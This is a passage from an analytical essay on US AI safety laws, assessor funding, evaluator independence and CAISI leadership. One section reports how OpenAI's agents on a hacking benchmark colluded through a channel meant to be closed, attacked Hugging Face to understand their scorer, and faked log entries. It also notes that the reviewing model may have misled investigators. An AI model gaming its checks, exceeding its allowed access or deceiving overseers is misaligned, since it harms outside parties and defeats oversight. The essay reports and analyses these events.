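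Open-source advocates thus went from one vote in five to one in nine, and specialists in the harms people feared from open models gained three seats. The academics might have sided with the advocates, but nothing guaranteed it. Strict conflict rules barred members from having a financial interest in any company the Board regulated, which would have excluded shareholders in Meta as well as OpenAI once those companies trained models large enough to be regulated. Members also had to refuse instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed a member could dismiss that member at will. A governor could therefore replace the open-source member over a vote the governor disliked.

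An earlier draft had the Division accredit auditors for three years at a time and required developers to get a certificate from an accredited auditor. The July amendments removed both requirements. Under the final bill, starting in 2026, each developer would have hired its own auditor every year. The auditor would have checked whether the developer was complying with the law, including its duty to follow its own safety protocol, but would not have had to run any capability tests. The developer would have published the auditor's report with redactions.

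### The objections to SB 1047 and the amendments

Critics of SB 1047 included OpenAI, Anthropic and several politicians. One argument against the bill was that it could unduly harm small open-source developers, according to a news report reposted as techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. Jeremy Howard wrote his 2024 essay on release and deployment with the bill in mind. SB 1047 regulated release itself, so publishing weights would have triggered the law even if the developer never ran a service.

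People also feared that the state would keep lowering the threshold, and that developers would have to build a remote off switch into models that others had downloaded. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said that only the legislature could change the $100 million minimum. It also said that the open-source community could "rest easy" about an "immutable kill switch", because developers needed to be able to shut down only models they controlled.

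The committee was right about the $100 million minimum. The overseer could change the computing threshold, but the law could not cover an original model that cost less than that. The July draft was ambiguous about shutdown because its definition referred to "a covered model" without saying that the developer had to control it. The August text added that condition. It also let people spend up to $10 million fine-tuning a copy before they counted as developers with duties of their own.

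These changes helped people who adapt published models but did little for the original developer, who still had to take reasonable care that cheaply modified copies would not cause a critical harm. Removing Llama 2's refusals had cost about $200, so a developer could hardly call refusals a reasonable safeguard. If the underlying model was dangerous enough, the developer could have complied only by keeping the weights private. Safety advocates could reasonably regard this as the purpose of the bill. For open-source advocates, it meant that who sat on the Board mattered less than what a court would later call "unreasonable".

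Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He acknowledged the risks, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later noted, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them.

### The three laws of 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official category of assessor, the independent verification organisation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Illinois had already enacted SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire an auditor (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

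| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the assessor | A state agency, under criteria due by 2028 | Auditors must register from 2029, but the state does not endorse them | Nobody; the developer chooses |
| Must developers hire one? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Who pays | The assessed company may, at market rates and never according to the result | The assessed company may pay reasonable compensation | The developer, never according to the result |
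| Conflicts barred | Dependence on the assessed company, or control by it | Auditing one's own work; seeking a job with the client during the audit; assigning people who worked on the subject for the client in the past 12 months | A financial interest of either party in the other |
| What the public sees | The agency's criteria | The auditor's registration details and procedures, with trade secrets removed | A summary and a redacted copy of the audit report |
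| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |
| Open weights | No special provision | No special provision | Publishing weights counts as deployment |

In early 2025, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued for injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that one of these bodies had certified its model, a protection that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described as civil immunity. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to rebut, and then removed it. Legislators also considered a state commission on AI safety before settling on the Government Operations Agency.

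Open-source advocates had more reason to worry about the early version of the bill than about the final one. If certifiers had expected developers to monitor users and cut off abusers, closed laboratories could have earned the legal protection, but open-weight developers could not have. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the final version a voluntary framework. Nobody needs an assessment to develop or deploy a model in California. A judge or jury may still consider that a developer underwent an audit, although this does not settle the case. A university group that could not afford an audit would have to defend itself without that evidence.

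AB 1405 makes it illegal for unregistered auditors to sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It covers only those audits, so volunteers who download open models and publish tests of them do not need to register. Registration is weak evidence of an auditor's ability, because applicants describe their own services, qualifications and procedures, and the state publishes what they send. The auditor's report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require the client to publish it.

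Legislators weakened one of the bill's conflict-of-interest rules. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or negotiating for such a job during the audit, but they can apply the day after it ends. This does little to settle doubts about where auditors hope to work next, though the stricter rule would have made hiring harder for audit firms, since few people have the skills and many of them will want to work at a laboratory at some point.

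### What the Illinois auditor checks

Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo an outside audit. According to DLA Piper (2026), it was the only AI law in the United States with such a requirement as of July 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, and its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying and modification. The law would therefore cover an open release by Meta if the model were large enough. A small nonprofit that released an equally large model would have to publish some basic information about it but would not need an audit.

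The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements on safety planning and disclosure. The main one is that the company publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and follow it. The company chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In the invented case of the 300 volunteers, 40 novices in 100 succeeded with the new model, 3 more than with an older open one. One company might promise not to release any model with which more than 25 novices in 100 succeed. Another might promise not to release a model that raises the number who succeed by more than 10 in 100 over older models. If both companies released this model, an auditor would have to report that the first had broken its framework and the second had followed its own.

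This should reassure advocates who fear that outsiders will decide how much risk is too much. But it also makes the law nearly useless for carrying out the compromise, because a developer can write a lenient framework.

The Illinois law doesn't count dangerous information as an added risk if similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, its term for large general-purpose AI models. An older open foundation model that would give the same answer therefore doesn't count as an existing source. SB 1047 was more generous to open releases. It excluded information that an ordinary person could get from any source other than a model covered by the bill, so a smaller open model would have counted.

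Illinois requires more openness about the assessors than California does. The audit report must list the people involved, any conflicts of interest and the methods used. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. But the developer proposes the redactions, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security. It can also forbid auditors to take notes or require them to read documents on its premises. An open-source advocate could learn from the published report who did the audit but might still be unable to check the findings.

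Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2027, a large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file before it can deploy a model in Illinois. The statement identifies the company and its owners, and filing it does not require passing a test. The audits start a year later, which gives auditors about a year and a half to build their expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

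### When the client chooses and pays

All three laws allow the assessed company to pay its assessor, and the Illinois law also requires the company to choose the assessor. SB 813 and SB 315 forbid payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a favourable report, but they don't stop a dissatisfied client from hiring someone else the next year. An auditor with four clients that each pay a fixed fee of $1 million a year could lose a quarter of its income after a severe report on one of them. The danger is greater in a small market, and the Illinois law covers only the few companies that train models above a certain size and earn more than $500 million a year.

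There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this incentive matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly selected some factories and assigned auditors to them. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new system they reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment alone contributed. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than a confidential review of a laboratory's safety procedures. Still,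 random assignment would prevent a company from choosing a lenient auditor, and neither California nor Illinois has adopted it or central payment.

Support in kind raises a similar problem. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An assessor that needs such credits for its next investigation has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The credits don't show that METR softened its findings, and METR might not have been able to run an investigation of this size without them.

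Auditors would tend to be too lenient towards the companies that pay them, including those that publish weights. Meta could probably find an accommodating auditor as easily as OpenAI could. Open developers are at risk when an auditor that earns most of its income from closed laboratories assesses a competitor that gives its models away, on behalf of someone else such as a regulator or an insurer. The auditor could then have a reason to be harsh, because doing so would favour its usual clients. The conflict rules in the three laws mostly cover ties between the auditor and the company under assessment, so they might miss ties to that company's rivals. AB 1405 comes closest to covering them, with a general ban on relationships that would impair an auditor's objectivity.

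### Who writes the standards

SB 813 requires California's agency to convene working groups to help identify standards that auditors can measure companies against. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Having competitors in the groups should stop one laboratory from writing rules around its own product, but it does not protect open-weight developers. OpenAI and Anthropic can both gain from a standard that no open model can meet, such as one requiring developers to suspend abusive accounts. The agency may add open-source developers to the groups and may consult startups, universities and civil society organisations, but it doesn't have to give any of them a place, whereas SB 1047 reserved a seat for the open-source community.

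OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the California bills after criticising SB 1047. A suspicious advocate will see two closed laboratories welcoming a system whose standards their engineers can help to write. A more ordinary explanation is that the laws are voluntary and cost the companies very little. Support also came from outside the laboratories. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists an organisation called Fathom as the bill's source, and Omidyar Network's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026), a letter from a philanthropic investor, endorsed both bills.

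The standards would matter much more if assessment became compulsory. According to DLA Piper, a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the US government license verification organisations and require large developers to hire them. Virginia has asked its officials to study a similar system. Standards that California's working groups write for volunteers could easily become a starting point for compulsory rules. That possibility is a better reason for open-source advocates to seek places in those groups than anything in SB 813 itself.

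In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-led body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, pay its fees and submit to its examiners. FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business, and is itself supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. This model would largely stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, since a broker can't replace FINRA with another examiner.

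The FINRA model is much closer than the state laws to the licensing board that Howard warned against in 2023. Expulsion works on brokers because they need to keep trading. It would do little to a developer whose weights were already public, so an AI version would have to act before release to affect open models. A group that gives its models away would also find membership fees harder to pay. FINRA partly addresses the fear that large firms would control such a body, because it reserves board seats for small firms and has more public board members than industry ones. An AI body could also reserve seats for open-weight developers, which would give them more power than the seat in SB 1047, whose Board had no say over individual releases.

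## Philanthropic and laboratory money behind METR and Epoch AI

METR and Epoch AI, two nonprofits whose measurements often come up in arguments about open models, get most of their money from donors, whereas auditors under the Illinois law will earn fees from the companies they audit. Epoch AI collects data on the AI industry and runs benchmarks, and it produced a much-quoted estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. Donations make an assessor less dependent on the companies it assesses, but several of the wealthiest donors in this field have also invested in Anthropic.

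### Grants, contracts and free credits

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier laboratories make or direct. Its rules used to be less strict. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal that laboratory staff could donate if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

METR's donors include the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at the conference organisation TED; Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife; the Packard Foundation; and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. UK AISI is also a donor, so one assessor partly funds another. METR names these donors without giving amounts. Longterm Wiki, a reference site written with help from AI and so a weak source, puts the Audacious Project's award at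 $38 million for METR and RAND together, including $17 million for METR. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* reproduces a grant record showing another $548,000 in 2025, including matching funds, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided that money.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has given Epoch about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $47.8 million is roughly 96% of the listed donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for another $1.2 million.

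Epoch also does paid work for laboratories, such as building benchmarks and evaluating models. Its clients since 2024 include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, but doesn't publish what each company paid. Before taking on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It also keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it gains financially when AI companies do well. It reasons that any gains will let it do more when its work matters most.

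METR also depends on free access to models, which Barnes counted among its conflicting incentives. The credits METR used while investigating OpenAI's agents were worth $400,000 at list price, nearly three-quarters of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant. Serving those requests probably cost OpenAI much less, but METR would have had to pay the full price.

### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

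Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz and Schmidt both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn led the round, according to Anthropic's announcement at the time. All three men have therefore had money in one of the closed laboratories while they or their foundations paid for outside research on AI risk.

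In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. If that is right, they have much less to gain personally from a rise in Anthropic's value, but their philanthropy would still have more to spend.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and long helped to run it, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. He has disclosed that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed on its grant page that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic.

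Coefficient Giving forbids its staff from trading shares on a restricted list or using inside information to trade. These rules do little about ties such as a marriage or an investment made years ago. Disclosing those ties lets readers take them into account but doesn't remove them.

The connection may soon grow, because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that this will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient as one of the two main organisations likely to channel the money, and calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives. METR's ban on donations from laboratory employees, as METR summarises it, would not obviously cover an Anthropic employee's gift to a general fund whose managers then chose to support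 METR.

METR's public list of donors doesn't name Coefficient Giving, although it ends with "many others". Epoch's dependence on Coefficient is much clearer. Coefficient also funds some of the journalism on these ties. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient is the publication's main funder.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that this network drew attention to speculative catastrophes and favoured licensing rules that would help OpenAI and Anthropic keep their lead. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied using the fellowships to push particular policies. In December Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from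 Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND defended its work as objective analysis.

These reports showed that the foundation funded people close to policymakers, but not that those people changed a decision on open models. Even if the network shaped the executive order, the NTIA report that followed from the order did not recommend banning open models.

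### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

Epoch's benchmark of advanced mathematics, FrontierMath, caused a more direct dispute about money. Epoch announced it in November 2024 as a set of hundreds of unpublished problems written with more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch reported that the best models could solve less than 2% of the problems, but did not mention that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark.

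On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch revised its paper at about the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote that six contributors had told her they had not known about OpenAI's privileged access, and that most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

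Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed orally not to train its models on them, but outsiders could not check whether it kept that promise.

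Epoch later disclosed what OpenAI owned and could see, and withheld the solutions to a set of problems so it could test models on them independently. It now openly describes FrontierMath as a benchmark that OpenAI commissioned, and promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. In March 2025 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $70,000 to improve the benchmark.

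Withholding some problems is a real but small safeguard. The hardest tier, which OpenAI also commissioned, has 50 problems, of which Epoch AI published two and withheld 20 from OpenAI. If a model can solve a quarter of the problems without cheating, its success rate on the 20 withheld problems could still differ from its rate on the other 28 by up to about 25 percentage points by chance alone. Comparing the two rates would therefore expose only large-scale cheating.

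The arrangement also disadvantaged open developers. DeepSeek had no comparable access to the problems, so a comparison of open and closed models on FrontierMath could rank OpenAI's models too high even if Epoch graded every answer fairly. The effect on Epoch's broader comparisons is probably small, because its index of model capabilities draws on more than three dozen benchmarks.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

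METR depends on closed laboratories for access, but it had to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company at the centre of the open-source movement. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Cotra had previously overseen AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy.

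The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents stuck with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages in a software store that OpenAI had connected to all of them, although it had meant to keep them isolated.

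About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for getting it the wrong way. OpenAI had never turned on such a check. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, largely to learn how the scorer worked, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. METR examined roughly 1,300 agent records and found faked entries in at least 96. As far as METR could see, all of these entries were small tests.

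According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that understanding the scorer was the more important motive. It both corrected the company's account and documented a serious failure to isolate agents, which suggests it was willing to embarrass OpenAI.

OpenAI still set the dates that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. Hugging Face would presumably have wanted an answer about the safeguards.

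METR also could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, which OpenAI had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, but Sol was itself the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled METR.

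OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted, but readers cannot check this.

OpenAI loosened some of the limits during the work. It first supplied about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 records, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR traced a random sample of messages and estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

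METR acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. It had made a similar admission in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto that report, but each could have withdrawn from the project without METR telling anyone. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the public can't know how many such claims a less dependent assessor would have published.

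### Evaluators with a desk in the laboratory

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Besides testing the finished model, as outsiders can, evaluators inside a company can read training records and ask engineers why they made their choices. For example, a researcher at OpenAI told METR's team that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed one another. METR's terms ruled out investigating this, but an embedded evaluator with a broader remit could have done so.

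The same access makes the evaluator more dependent on its host. The company can end the arrangement, and much of what the evaluator has learned is confidential, so it is hard to use elsewhere. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes proposals under discussion to have laboratory staff watch embedded evaluators and bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. These rules would make it hard for an evaluator to replace a difficult host with another. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the balance of power between companies and evaluators "lopsided".

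Two people familiar with the negotiations over publication terms told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

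Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is fairly generous. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff members have desks, company equipment and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or privileged legal advice, and they generally can't see the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can only demand redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing their content. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

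Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has much closer commercial ties to the laboratory. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Both Accenture and METR work inside Anthropic, but only METR would meet that standard.

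OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but judged that their access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

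The rule about employees has mattered more since October, when OpenAI dismissed three staff members for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators inside OpenAI may have good access to documents but get few frank answers from the people who wrote them.

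### What bias would look like in the results

Research on medicines gives a reason to take funding seriously. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference, so careful methods alone don't prove independence.

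The authors of that review could compare studies of similar products under different sponsors. Few such comparisons exist for AI models. Critics of METR and Epoch also have several different suspicions, and each one predicts different results:

| Suspicion | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Assessors go easy on laboratories that pay them or give them access | Outsiders without those ties, given the same evidence, reach harsher conclusions |
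| Assessors favour closed laboratories over open competitors | Differently funded testers find the same open models less dangerous |
| Donors who fear catastrophe get alarming research | Reassuring results stay unpublished, or corrections mostly reduce the estimated danger |

Epoch's record counts against a simple version of the first suspicion. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it on FrontierMath and reported a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. The released model differed from the December version, and OpenAI had used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But Epoch published a figure that was awkward for the company that had commissioned the benchmark, and METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was also awkward for OpenAI.

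A milder version of that suspicion has better support, since METR itself says its relationships with companies affected what it included. Its omission of some unflattering claims would not show up in any score, and critics who look only for false statements would miss it.

On the third suspicion, METR has published at least one clearly deflating result. In a randomised trial in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. METR presents this finding to potential donors as one of its achievements in *Why donate?*. The result suited neither donors who expect rapid progress towards dangerous AI nor laboratories that sell coding tools. But publishing one such result doesn't rule out that METR withheld others.

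The second suspicion matters most to open-source advocates, but the evidence on it is the thinnest. In 2025 METR found that DeepSeek's models performed about as well as closed models from some months earlier. An advocate can read this as reassurance that open models added little new danger, while a sceptic can reply that it also made the closed laboratories look further ahead. The finding is consistent with both readings, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

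METR's working relationships also differ between open and closed developers. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments since 2023, 19 of them done in partnership with companies. The other three, done without any company's involvement, covered only Chinese open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. METR could test these without asking because anyone could download the weights. It therefore had no access to lose by criticising DeepSeek, but had reason to be tactful about OpenAI and Anthropic. If METR was tactful about them, its reports would tend to make open models look worse by comparison, even if it had no prejudice against open models. Outsiders can check for this by rerunning the DeepSeek tests, but they can't repeat METR's work on the model that attacked Hugging Face.

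## Leadership and political control of the US government institute

Congress funds CAISI, so it doesn't face the questions about donors that METR and Epoch AI do. But it answers to the Commerce Secretary and, through him, to the president. It lost two directors between April and July 2026. By November it had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

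The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency known for careful work on measurement. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". In autumn 2026, after President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Here, CAISI refers to the institute under all three names.

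### Paul Christiano and the threatened resignations

The first public dispute over the institute's staff came in March 2024, when VentureBeat reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. Christiano had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began as Beth Barnes's evaluation team. The employees reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, a view that prioritizes humanity's long-term future, could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also claimed the department had rushed him through the hiring process.

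The report relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge". VentureBeat did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, so the opposition could have been widespread or limited to a couple of scientists. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo still named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April. He was one of seven leaders listed in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. No mass resignation appears to have followed.

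Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice of Christiano, telling VentureBeat that he was "extremely qualified" for the tasks Biden's executive order had given the institute, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Christiano is a computer scientist with no background in weapons, so this defence is slightly odd. A better one is that he had helped to develop the standard method of training models on human ratings of their answers, and that his nonprofit had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. Very few people had done either by early 2024.

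Kaushik also sympathised with the worried scientists. He said NIST was used to "methodical measurement research" and the government was now asking it to evaluate hypothetical risks. This objection is more serious than the one about Christiano's social circle. A measurement agency can check a thermometer against a known temperature, but it has no similar reference for checking a test of catastrophic AI risk.

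Christiano also forecast a much higher risk from AI than many open-source advocates do. In a 2023 interview he put the chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people at roughly 10% to 20%, whereas Clément Delangue puts the chance of an existential catastrophe close to zero. This difference would matter much more if CAISI decided which models developers could publish than if it only measured them.

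In December 2023, lawmakers from both parties on the House Science Committee criticised NIST for a lack of transparency and for failing to announce a competitive process for research grants connected with the new institute. VentureBeat reported that the complaint centred on a possible grant to RAND, which had taken large sums from Open Philanthropy. An open competition would have largely resolved this complaint, but no procedure can establish whether someone with Christiano's forecasts will be fair.

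### Why Collin Burns lost the job

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He lost the position within days. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, cited a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

The department's account is blander. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published by the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The story originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but the Daily Signal later changed it.

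The accounts differ over whether Burns had started the job. In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, sided with the Post on this point, describing Burns as ousted four days into his tenure (Khanna, 2026). Someone can be four days into a job and still in onboarding, so the accounts may differ only in wording. The larger difference is that only the Post gave a reason. The department's statement neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that Anthropic was the problem.

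The Post's explanation is plausible given the timing. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). But Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the company's Mythos model, so the government wasn't avoiding Anthropic altogether.

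If the Post is right, officials removed Burns because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, his former employer. Open-source advocates who don't want former Anthropic staff judging open models might welcome his removal, but a White House that can dismiss a director for having worked at a company it dislikes could also dismiss one for having worked at Hugging Face, or for reporting that a favoured company's model is dangerous.

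His replacement, Chris Fall, had no such history. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He would have passed almost any test of independence from the laboratories. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, he resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. The department told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, would also serve as acting director of CAISI. In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

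### Which ties should disqualify a tester

Few people without ties to a laboratory know how to test frontier models. A ban on such ties would therefore leave CAISI with people like Fall, who can manage a scientific organisation but would need others to judge whether a test was good. People also leave the government for laboratories. Dean Ball advised the White House on technology for much of 2025, moved to a think tank and then joined OpenAI to lead a new team, as River Page reported in The Free Press.

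Federal ethics law mostly tries to manage such ties without excluding the people who have them. It uses three kinds of rule, and each leaves a gap that matters to open-weight developers:

| Rule | What US federal law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
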